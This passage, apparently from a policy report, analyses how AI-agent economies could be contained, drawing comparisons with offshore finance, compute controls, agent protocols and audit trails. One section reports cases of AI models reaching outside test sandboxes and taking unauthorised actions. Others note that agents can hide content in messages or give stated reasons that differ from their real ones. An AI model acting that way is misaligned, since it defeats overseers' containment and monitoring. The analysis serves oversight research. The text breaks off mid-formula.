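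Money is harder for a regulator to control than an AI agent. Freezing a bank account achieves nothing once the customer has transferred the balance. An agent that moves from one cloud to another still needs the second provider's hardware for as long as it runs, so that provider can shut it down.

Egan and Heim borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. Under their proposal, American compute providers would verify the identity of customers whose total use passed a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which could order providers to deny access. Providers would also confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, to prevent an AI system from renting hardware for itself. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other researchers described compute providers more broadly as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, with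 four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules.

The 2023 threshold was meant to catch the training of powerful models. Egan and Heim explicitly left out inference, the computing needed to run a model after training. This matters for agents because running one takes far less hardware than training the model behind it.

Epoch AI's figures illustrate the difference. With a million H100 equivalents, a developer could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so each run would occupy tens of thousands of chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference, to serve around a billion users. Based on its capacity at the end of that year, that is one H100 equivalent for roughly every 1,150 users.

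Most of those users were idle most of the time, and an agent that works all day needs much more computing power. But even if it needed 100 times as much as the average user, one chip could run 11 agents. A company with several hundred agents would then need only a few dozen chips, far too few to reach a threshold designed for training. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a company would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

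A cloud provider also knows little about what an agent is doing. Its customer may be an AI developer that sells model access to a software company, which sells an agent to the principal. The provider sees the developer's total use, while the developer sees the requests that reach its model. For agents, it would make more sense to put the main checks on developers and marketplaces, and to keep the power to cut off hardware as a backup.

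In offshore banking, a large bank can pass some regulatory duties to smaller firms. Parrinello describes a study of leaked records from a major bank in the Isle of Man, which did not itself have to report 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The rules let it leave the reporting to investment funds, trust companies and other smaller firms, some of them controlled by the bank's own clients. Large AI operators could likewise pass their checks down to thousands of small resellers, and the regulator would then lose the advantage of having only a few firms to supervise.

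### Power without clear authority

Even if a provider can technically cut off a customer, a government may lack the legal right to order it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The duty would also have applied to the providers' foreign resellers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA collected its text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

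In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of Biden-era controls. This would leave no American export control on renting out cloud computing, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. Providers might still need a licence if they knew that a customer was training a model for a Chinese company, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains.

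Chinese companies could thus rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that it could disrupt cloud companies, which had assumed for nearly 20 years that providing computing power did not count as an export. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

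The government has also tried to control the chips themselves. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In November it issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the existing chip controls, as Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Congress was meanwhile negotiating over the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to check whether they had been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrived.

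A government can still impose strict controls on AI developers, despite this record of delays and reversals in controlling compute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them, including its own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

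A single letter restricted worldwide access to some of the most capable models, while the G20's 300 treaties could not restrict bank deposits in any comparable way. The letter is the clearest evidence that having few suppliers gives a government unusual power, although it covered who could use the models, not what agents could trade. It also shows that this power belongs mainly to one government, which might use it for purposes unrelated to containing agents.

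### Rival states and compute havens

American dominance doesn't help if the danger comes from agents running in China. Chinese companies own chips that American regulators cannot switch off, most of them probably in China. Their governments and customers may not want the same rules. An agreement that covered agents worldwide would therefore need at least the United States and China. That is far fewer governments than a tax agreement needs, but either could block it alone.

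Using the control can also weaken it, which is Goodhart's boundary problem between states. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services because it would encourage China to develop its own supply or find another source, and would cost American companies market share.

Other countries could compete to host AI much as small states compete for deposits. A data centre brings investment and tax revenue, so a government might try to attract one by offering lighter rules for agents. American companies commonly build data centres abroad, so a chip may run outside the country where its owner is headquartered. If that home country regulates only what happens on its own territory, a compute haven becomes possible, but moving chips abroad achieves little if its rules also cover companies' foreign data centres.

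Creating such a haven is harder than creating a financial one. A state can start registering investment funds by passing a law, but a data centre needs chips and electricity. OpenAI's computing used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A small island could not supply that much power. It would also need a company willing to sell it chips, and the United States can influence such sales.

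A haven that only ran agents could be much smaller. If its power use and number of users per chip matched OpenAI's, a cluster equal to 1,000 H100s would need about as much electricity as 860 homes and could serve more than a million people. A draft American chip rule, apparently the one the government withdrew in March, reportedly put purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in its lightest category. Even those buyers would probably have faced detailed KYC checks, according to Fudan University. A rule about training could reasonably treat such a purchase as minor, but it would be a lot of hardware for running agents.

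The haven's owners would also need a good model to run on it. If the leading developers refused to supply one, the owners would have to use an open-weight model or steal a closed one.

### The cost of relying on a few firms

Concentration makes agents easier to stop, both deliberately and by accident. Anthropic and OpenAI share few of their main suppliers, but each depends on a handful, and some suppliers depend on one another. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A technical fault or a mistaken order at one large provider could halt agents at several companies that seemed independent.

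A regulator might also hesitate to cut off a very large provider. If one company ran a third of the agents in an economy, shutting it out could interrupt payments, deliveries and customer service at once. The threat would be most credible against small operators, which matter least. Narrower powers, such as suspending one customer's access or slowing a particular kind of transaction, would be more useful. These need the provider's cooperation and good records of who is using what.

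Finance has the opposite weakness. No single regulator can stop all offshore business, but no single failure can stop it either.

### How much of the supply a rule would have to cover

Covering only some havens failed to stop tax evasion largely because the remaining havens could accept almost unlimited deposits, since a bank needs hardly any extra space to hold another million dollars. AI providers outside the rules need hardware for every agent they take in, so their spare capacity limits how many agents can move to them at first.

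Suppose a rule covers a share *c* of the world's AI compute, and agents use a share *a* of all compute, spread evenly. Let *s* be the share of uncovered compute that is free for new customers. The largest share of covered agents that could move is then

*s*(1 − *c*) ÷ *ac*

Epoch AI doesn't publish *a* or *s*, so the results below are based on guesses that agents use 20% of all compute and that 10% of the uncovered compute is free.

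| Share of compute the rule covers | Largest share of covered agents that could move |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 71% (the five largest owners) | 20% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A rule would need to cover 60% of compute to keep the share of agents that leave below one third, the leakage that Aiyar and colleagues found among British business loans. The five largest owners already hold more than 60%. But if 30% of uncovered compute were unused, the rule would need to cover 82%, and one that covered only those five owners would let up to 61% of agents leave.

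Spare capacity looks scarce now, since Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply. The limit would loosen over time because owners the rule doesn't cover could switch their chips from other work, such as choosing advertisements, if running agents paid more, and could use the profits to buy more hardware. A rule that worked well in its first year might therefore need wider coverage later, as in the gradual campaign against tax havens.

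The five owners would also have to apply the rule to everything that ran on their chips. Meta uses its compute internally and doesn't rent it out, so a duty that applied only to cloud customers would miss it. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of including companies' internal computing, and an agent rule would need to include it. The rule would also depend on whether operators were willing to enforce it when doing so lost them business.

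Covering most of the world's compute could be enough to prevent a crash caused by millions of agents, but containing one dangerous agent requires covering much more. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the world's total was higher. So a rule that covered 99.98% of the world's compute would still leave out the equivalent of more than 1,200 H100s, and a single agent might need less than one.

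## Can agents move to another platform or model and carry on?

Moving an AI agent is more complicated than moving money between banks. A customer who transfers $10,000 can use it at the new bank as before. An agent combines a model with instructions, memory, credentials, money and a reputation, and a different company may control each of them. Whether a principal can take an agent out of a sandbox economy and carry on depends on which of these they can copy and how easily they can replace the others.

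### The parts of an agent

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to arrange deliveries and wants to move it to a platform with fewer rules. The agent's instructions are a few pages of text, which the company can copy in seconds. Its memory, such as notes on which carriers arrive late, also takes up little space, but the old platform often stores it in a form that works nowhere else. Faisal explains in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable* (2026) that an agent accumulates skills, plug-in settings, documents and the working habits of the team around it, and has to start from scratch after a change of vendor.

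A closed model stays with its developer, because users send requests to it and never hold a copy. If the new platform doesn't offer the same model, the furniture maker needs a substitute, which may respond differently to the same instructions. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told congressional investigators it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It said it could switch away from most of the other models it used.

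Passwords and access keys are short pieces of text too, but their issuer can cancel them. Nobody can copy money, and moving it takes the cooperation of whoever holds it. A reputation consists of other people's records. If the agent's 2,000 good ratings are in the old marketplace's database, the new marketplace can't look them up and may have no reason to trust them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to establish trust with verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that other parties can check. An agent could then carry certificates of good conduct from one marketplace to the next. That would be fairer to honest users, but it would also remove one of their reasons to stay in the old marketplace.

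Unlike money, an agent can also be copied, which leaves the original in place. The furniture maker could keep its agent inside the sandbox and run a second one outside with the same instructions and memory. Deleting one would not affect the other. A regulator who wanted to stop both would do better to cancel their keys, freeze their funds or cut off their access to a model.

### One task, three companies

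A principal does not always need to move an agent, because an agent inside a sandbox can hire one outside. Two interoperability protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data and has since become the standard way to do this, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and the same foundation has housed both protocols since August 2026.

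In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs the agent is called the host. Tools and data sources are provided by programs called servers, and the host creates a separate client to communicate with each one. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host most of the control. The host keeps the full conversation, decides which connections to allow and handles the user's consent. A server receives only the information it needs for its job and cannot see into other servers.

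A2A starts with an agent card, a file that an agent's operator publishes at a fixed web address. The card lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how other agents can prove their identity to it. Another agent can then send it a message. The receiving agent either replies directly or opens a task with an ID and a status such as "working" or "completed". When the work is done, it sends back the result, called an artifact. The requesting agent gets no information about the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

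Suppose the furniture maker has to send a sofa from Leeds to Oslo. Its agent runs on another company's platform. The agent hires a haulier's agent, which hires a customs broker's agent.

| Step | What the platform sees | What the haulier sees | What the broker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The furniture maker's agent reads the order from a database (MCP) | Everything the agent does | Nothing | Nothing |
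| 2. It asks the haulier's agent for a delivery (A2A) | The request | The request | Nothing |
| 3. The haulier's agent checks lorries and prices (MCP) | A status | Everything its agent does | Nothing |
| 4. The haulier's agent asks the broker's agent for customs papers (A2A) | A status | The request | The request |
| 5. The broker's agent prepares the papers (MCP) | A status | A status | Everything its agent does |
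| 6. The results come back (A2A) | The delivery booking | The papers and the booking | The papers |

The platform can no longer follow the task from step 3, and the haulier can no longer follow the broker's part from step 5. All the broker knows about the sofa is what the haulier's agent passed on. The platform may never learn that a broker took part, and it would get the same status messages if the haulier's agent ran on an open-weight model in another country. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when different people and organisations control the agents, there may be nobody with access to the state of the whole system.

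This secrecy is deliberate. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an early version of the standard, lists among its main goals letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state. A haulier has good commercial reasons not to show customers its costs or its other clients. But a supervisor who relied on the platform for information would get only what the platform has access to.

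The July 2026 version of MCP partly remedies this by documenting a standard way to attach a tracing number to a request, so that monitoring software can follow the request from end to end, as mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains. An investigator could use the number to reconstruct the sofa's journey if all three companies passed it on, including when their agents switched from MCP to A2A, and then handed over their logs. A company that wanted to hide a step could leave the number off.

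A sandbox operator can therefore best intervene at step 2, when it can still read the request and refuse the connection. It could, for example, let its agents hire only agents from an approved list. The list would also have to cover subcontractors, and the operator would have to rely mostly on what the haulier tells it about them.

### Rivals working on common standards

By October 2026, there were enough of these standards that *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) was helping companies make sense of MCP, A2A and ARD. That month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, handed agent technologies to a neutral foundation to prevent fragmentation, according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Goodtech, 2026). In late November, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working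 together on protocols to let their agents communicate.

PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the software company Notion are developing standards for sharing a customer's information across different companies' agents. The group, announced on 7 December, calls itself Interoperable Context and has invited competitors to join. According to Faisal, its founders promise to adopt and extend any existing standards. MCP and A2A help an agent work with others from its current platform. This project goes further by addressing the memory and settings that now tie the agent to that platform.

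MCP has also become easier to use across many machines. Clients of a remote server used to have to keep returning to the same machine, unless the machines shared a record of every session. Since July, each request has contained everything the protocol needs, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent that moves no longer risks losing an open session, although each tool's owner can still reject its credentials.

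All of this lowers the cost of switching. In the earlier example, trading outside a sandbox saved users 3% of the value they traded. Suppose the furniture maker would spend $20,000 rebuilding its agent's memory and settings on a new platform, and lose $5,000 of business while the agent earned a new reputation. It would gain by leaving only if it traded more than about $833,000. If a common format cut the rebuilding cost to $2,000, the threshold would fall to about $233,000. Even with free rebuilding, the threshold would be about $167,000, because the new marketplace might not trust the old one's ratings. These figures are invented, but they suggest that reputation will make up a larger share of the cost of switching as technical standards improve.

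The companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do this work, and customers benefit when they can leave a bad supplier. Competition policy and containment conflict here. In banking, too, rules that make it easier to switch accounts also make it easier for deposits to leave.

### Models that nobody can recall

A principal who can't take a closed model along can download an open-weight one, and the developer can't switch off the copy. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

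American companies already use Chinese open-weight models for ordinary work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

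A bank supervisor can learn something about shadow banks from their dealings with banks, but a free download of an open model leaves no payments to the developer and no contract to inspect. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure, because people can run them on their own hardware. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from usage rankings. The News reported in March 2026 that Chinese models dominate the worldwide rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The rankings don't measure what share of all AI use they cover. A model downloaded once from Hugging Face could be used for a casual experiment or for 80,000 exchanges a day.

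Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, but the gap depends on the task. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu had matched the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee chairs conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, but Anthropic could choose who used its model, whereas anybody can download Zhipu's and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A lag of a few months would hardly matter for arranging deliveries.

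The hardware is a bigger obstacle for small users. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters, according to the newsletter Memorandum. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model takes 744 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, would reduce that to five.

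Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, ten cost about $175,000 a year. Few people would pay that to run one agent. But if each chip can serve 11 busy agents, as in the rough estimate for OpenAI's users, the ten could run 110 agents for about $1,600 each a year. Leaving would make sense for a large company or for a group of small firms that shared a server. Smaller open-weight models run on much cheaper machines, though they can do less.

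Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but governments can still regulate the people who use it. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Such rules would work far better on American companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which have offices, employees and a great deal to lose, than on criminals. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from China's DeepSeek.

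The supply of new open-weight models is also less secure than the supply of offshore bank accounts. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year. An outside sector built on open-weight models would therefore depend on a few developers continuing to give their work away. They might have good reason to continue. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that widespread use in factories and logistics generates data that helps improve the models.

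### A border made of permissions

Agents seem harder to contain than goods. According to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, if the US government tried to restrict Chinese open-weight models, it would face problems that it did not face with earlier trade barriers. An imported car has to pass through a port, where customs officers can stop it, but a 744-gigabyte model could be downloaded in about an hour and 40 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

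Most money doesn't pass through a port, and an offshore transfer only requires the banks involved to be willing to record it. The border for an agent is similar. Tomašev and colleagues would insulate an agent market partly with firewalls, which block any connection the firewall's owner has not allowed. An agent without permission to reach a system is outside it, regardless of where the system is located.

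The more important difference is that an international payment usually involves at least two banks, both legally required to look for suspicious transfers. An agent's connection to the internet may depend on one setting, and if an engineer gets it wrong, there may be nobody at the other end of the connection whose job is to notice.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

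The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, in that search and found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The gap in the boundary had gone unnoticed for months, even though the company kept detailed records and had strong reasons to look.

These incidents are poor evidence that agents will try to escape. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal what happened and no goals beyond the assigned task. The testers had asked for attacks and removed the usual safeguards. Only the models' actions, not the models themselves, reached outside the sandbox, so the company could still have shut the models down.

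The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do things there that its designers meant to allow only in a test. Money does not pose this risk, because its effects don't depend on where its owner thinks it is. Sandbox designers therefore shouldn't count on agents to behave differently once they are outside the sandbox.

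Fixing the settings may not be enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A working agent market would resemble the institute's test more than the misconfigured ones, since its agents would have some outside access by design.

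### Hosts and trading partners

An agent outside a sandbox still needs a host to run it and others willing to do business with it. Hosts expect payment, so a copy without funds will stop running when the bill is due. If the agent's principal pays, the host has a customer whose identity it can check. Payment is a weaker barrier when a free service meets the agent's needs. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, the model failed to pay for something it needed and found a free alternative.

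Businesses can also refuse to deal with agents. In November 2026, United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced measures to keep out unauthorised personal AI agents. The airline cited the risks of shared account details and unintended purchases. It also noted that check-in requires a human to confirm that the bags contain no banned substances. The airline's statement does not rule out agents it has authorised, although CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) calls the measures a ban.

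United's restrictions also cover bookings through travel agencies and websites that combine offers from several airlines. Otherwise, an agent United turned away could buy the same seat through an intermediary, much as a borrower who can't get a bank loan may get the bank's money through a non-bank lender. United says companies in banking and retail have taken similar steps.

Refusals like these could give a sandbox some of the value of a banking licence. If airlines, banks and shops accepted only agents with a verified owner and a record of good conduct, an agent that left the sandbox would lose most of its customers and suppliers, even if its principal could easily copy it to another platform. For example, the furniture maker could move its delivery agent in an afternoon, but every haulier might then refuse its orders.

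Businesses would have to tell agents and people apart, which is difficult when an agent logs in with its principal's password. They would also have to give up some sales. An airline with empty seats might accept every agent that can pay, and other airlines would then lose bookings by refusing them. Refusals would also have little effect on agents that mainly trade data, software and computing time with other agents outside.

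## Does recording every transaction make an agent economy easier to police than finance?

Bank supervisors learn about most transactions from reports that banks prepare themselves, often weeks later and in summary form. An agent economy could have much better records. Everything an agent does passes through software, so an operator could log every message, tool call and payment as it happens.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the log to include the main factors behind each decision. An investigator could then trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. Every agent, including those that other agents create, would have a verified owner, so every record would lead to a person or company.

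Parts of finance already have records nearly this complete, so it is possible to check how much they help.

### How a tamper-evident ledger works

The proposed ledger is append-only, so users can add entries but cannot change or remove them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

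The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *e*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the latest entry, *h*<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 500 records that the furniture maker's agent paid a haulier £400, and someone later changes it to £40. Fingerprint 500 no longer matches its entry. Recalculating that fingerprint makes fingerprint 501 wrong, and so on to the end of the ledger.

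An operator who changes an entry could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the chain alone is not enough to expose tampering. Somebody outside, such as a regulator, has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. A regulator who saved fingerprint 1,000 could detect any later change to the first 1,000 entries, even without having read them at the time. Outsiders also need to compare their copies, because an operator could keep two ledgers and show a different one to each inspector.

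If the log still matches its saved fingerprint, nobody has altered, deleted or reordered the entries since the fingerprint was saved. But the entries may have been false when the operator wrote them, or the operator may have left some out. For example, if a thief used an agent's stolen key, the log would attribute the thief's actions to the agent's owner and still match the fingerprint.

### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

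On 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost completely a few minutes later. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told Congress in December that some shares had sold for a penny or less and that the exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades (Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*). Computers carried out nearly all the trading in this "flash crash", so records of it existed.

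Regulators still needed months to reconstruct what had happened. In the first ten days, the SEC gathered and analysed data on more than 19 billion shares (Crenshaw, *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment*, 2023). The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

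Each market had its own data, which was often incomplete, and formats and clocks differed between markets. The data did not always show who had traded. To find out, SEC staff had to question one intermediary, study the answer and then question the next, which could take weeks, according to Schapiro.

The SEC's solution was the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that tracks every order for American shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. Each firm that handles an order reports it with an identifier, and the database's operator links the identifiers into a chain. CAT is the closest thing in finance to the ledger that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

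The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the database in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. By contrast, they had begun testing automatic halts for individual shares within about six weeks of the crash. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the total reached 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had expected running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

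Each record is still very cheap. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records. At that price, recording one line per transaction in an agent economy with 100 million transactions a day would cost about $160 a day. A negotiation between agents may run to several pages of text, but even if each transaction cost 1,000 times as much to record, the total would be less than $60 million a year. The cost of keeping records is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

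Getting rival firms to build and pay for a shared record was much harder, and the argument continues. The exchanges cut the database's 2026 budget to about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings, partly by shortening how long the database keeps its data (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed taking direct control of the database and paying for it with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The 29 exchanges and associations now responsible would give up that role, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

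The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by 100 milliseconds, but the fastest exchanges could already answer an order in under one millisecond in 2010. The combined record therefore might not show which of two orders came first. Logs from separate agent operators would have the same weakness, which would make it harder for an investigator to work out which agent started a chain of failures.

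### Half a million false alarms a day

The CAT records everything, whether or not it looks suspicious. Banks also send the government suspicious activity reports on transactions they think may involve a crime. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, along with 20.5 million reports on cash transactions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

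Investigators do use these reports. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects them, counted over 2.3 million searches with one of its search tools in fiscal 2024 (FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025)). According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, total searches exceeded 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, and 90% of the partners FinCEN surveyed said the data was valuable. Teams that review the reports with criminal investigators from the IRS, the federal tax agency, seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025. But none of these figures shows what share of the reports anybody read, or how many concerned a real crime.

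Most alarms in a large market are likely to be false. Suppose agents make 100 million transactions a day, of which 10,000 are illicit, and a detector catches 99% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day it would raise about 9,900 correct alarms and 500,000 false ones.

| | Illicit | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Transactions flagged | 9,900 | 499,950 |

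Only 1.9% of the 509,850 alarms are right. The detector is excellent, but legitimate transactions outnumber illicit ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about 500,000 false alarms. If a person needed ten minutes to check each alarm, the market would need about 10,600 people working eight hours every day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half the alarms to be right.

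Knowing who owns each agent makes criminals much easier to find. Suppose the market has a million owners who each make 100 transactions a day, and 100 of them are criminals who make only illicit transactions. An honest owner sets off one false alarm every two days on average, while a criminal sets off 99 alarms a day. If false alarms occur at random, an inspector who looked only at owners with more than ten alarms a day would find nearly all the criminals and hardly anyone else.

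Criminals could respond by spreading their illicit transactions across many owners. If 10,000 owners each make one illicit transaction a day among 99 legitimate ones, they are hard to distinguish from honest owners. Flagging owners with at least two alarms would catch about 3,900 of the criminals along with 89,000 honest owners. In practice, false alarms also aren't random, since an honest company with an unusual business may set them off every day. Verifying owners is therefore most useful when new ones are hard to recruit or invent.

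### Crime on a public ledger

Public blockchains come closer to a complete record than banks do. They link records with hashes, and anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next years later. Criminals still use them, and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025.

A blockchain address is a string of characters with no name attached. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can control an address and trade with it without a person having to open an account. Investigators can often see exactly where stolen money has gone but not know who holds it, or lack the power to take it back. A ledger that links each address to a verified owner would identify the holder, but recovering the money would still depend on whether somebody can stop a payment or reach the owner in court.

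### What the records leave out

A log covers only the activity that its operator has the authority to record. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers shares and options but not futures, although the flash crash involved both securities and futures markets. An agent marketplace would similarly lose track of a task when its agents hired help outside the marketplace, as the furniture maker's platform did once the haulier's agent took over. A regulator can fill such gaps only by widening the duty to report.

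When several operators each hold part of the record, somebody has to combine the parts. Gong describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent and analysis from a third, pays another service to carry out the trade, and stores its audit trail somewhere else. A single company that runs an entire market, as in an online game, doesn't have this problem. Judging by the CAT, participants in other markets must all use compatible identifiers and formats, and should agree on them before a crisis. Agent developers already have shared protocols, which the exchanges of 2010 largely lacked, but these don't require anyone to hand over a log.

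A complete record can also leave it unclear why someone acted. In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the price of a share-index future. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's software placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them so they stayed a few price levels away from where they might find a buyer. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the software then cancelled the vast majority of the orders.

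The contract traded on only one exchange, so nobody had to combine data from different markets to see the orders. Yet the software ran on more than 400 trading days over five years before the charges. The law firm Hagens Berman says a whistleblower it represented prompted the case. Honest traders also cancel orders. The offence, known as spoofing, depends on whether the trader ever meant to trade, and an order book contains no direct evidence of that.

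An agent's log could contain better evidence than financial records do, such as the principal's instructions and the agent's own account of its reasons. But a principal can phrase an instruction innocently, an agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice, and ordinary-looking messages can carry hidden content. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating, so there would be no messages to find.

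Harm is hardest to find in individual records when it appears only in the combined effect of many agents' acts. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, demonstrates this with a lending simulation in which 200 software components assess applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. One group has short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain.

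Each component marks applicants down for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

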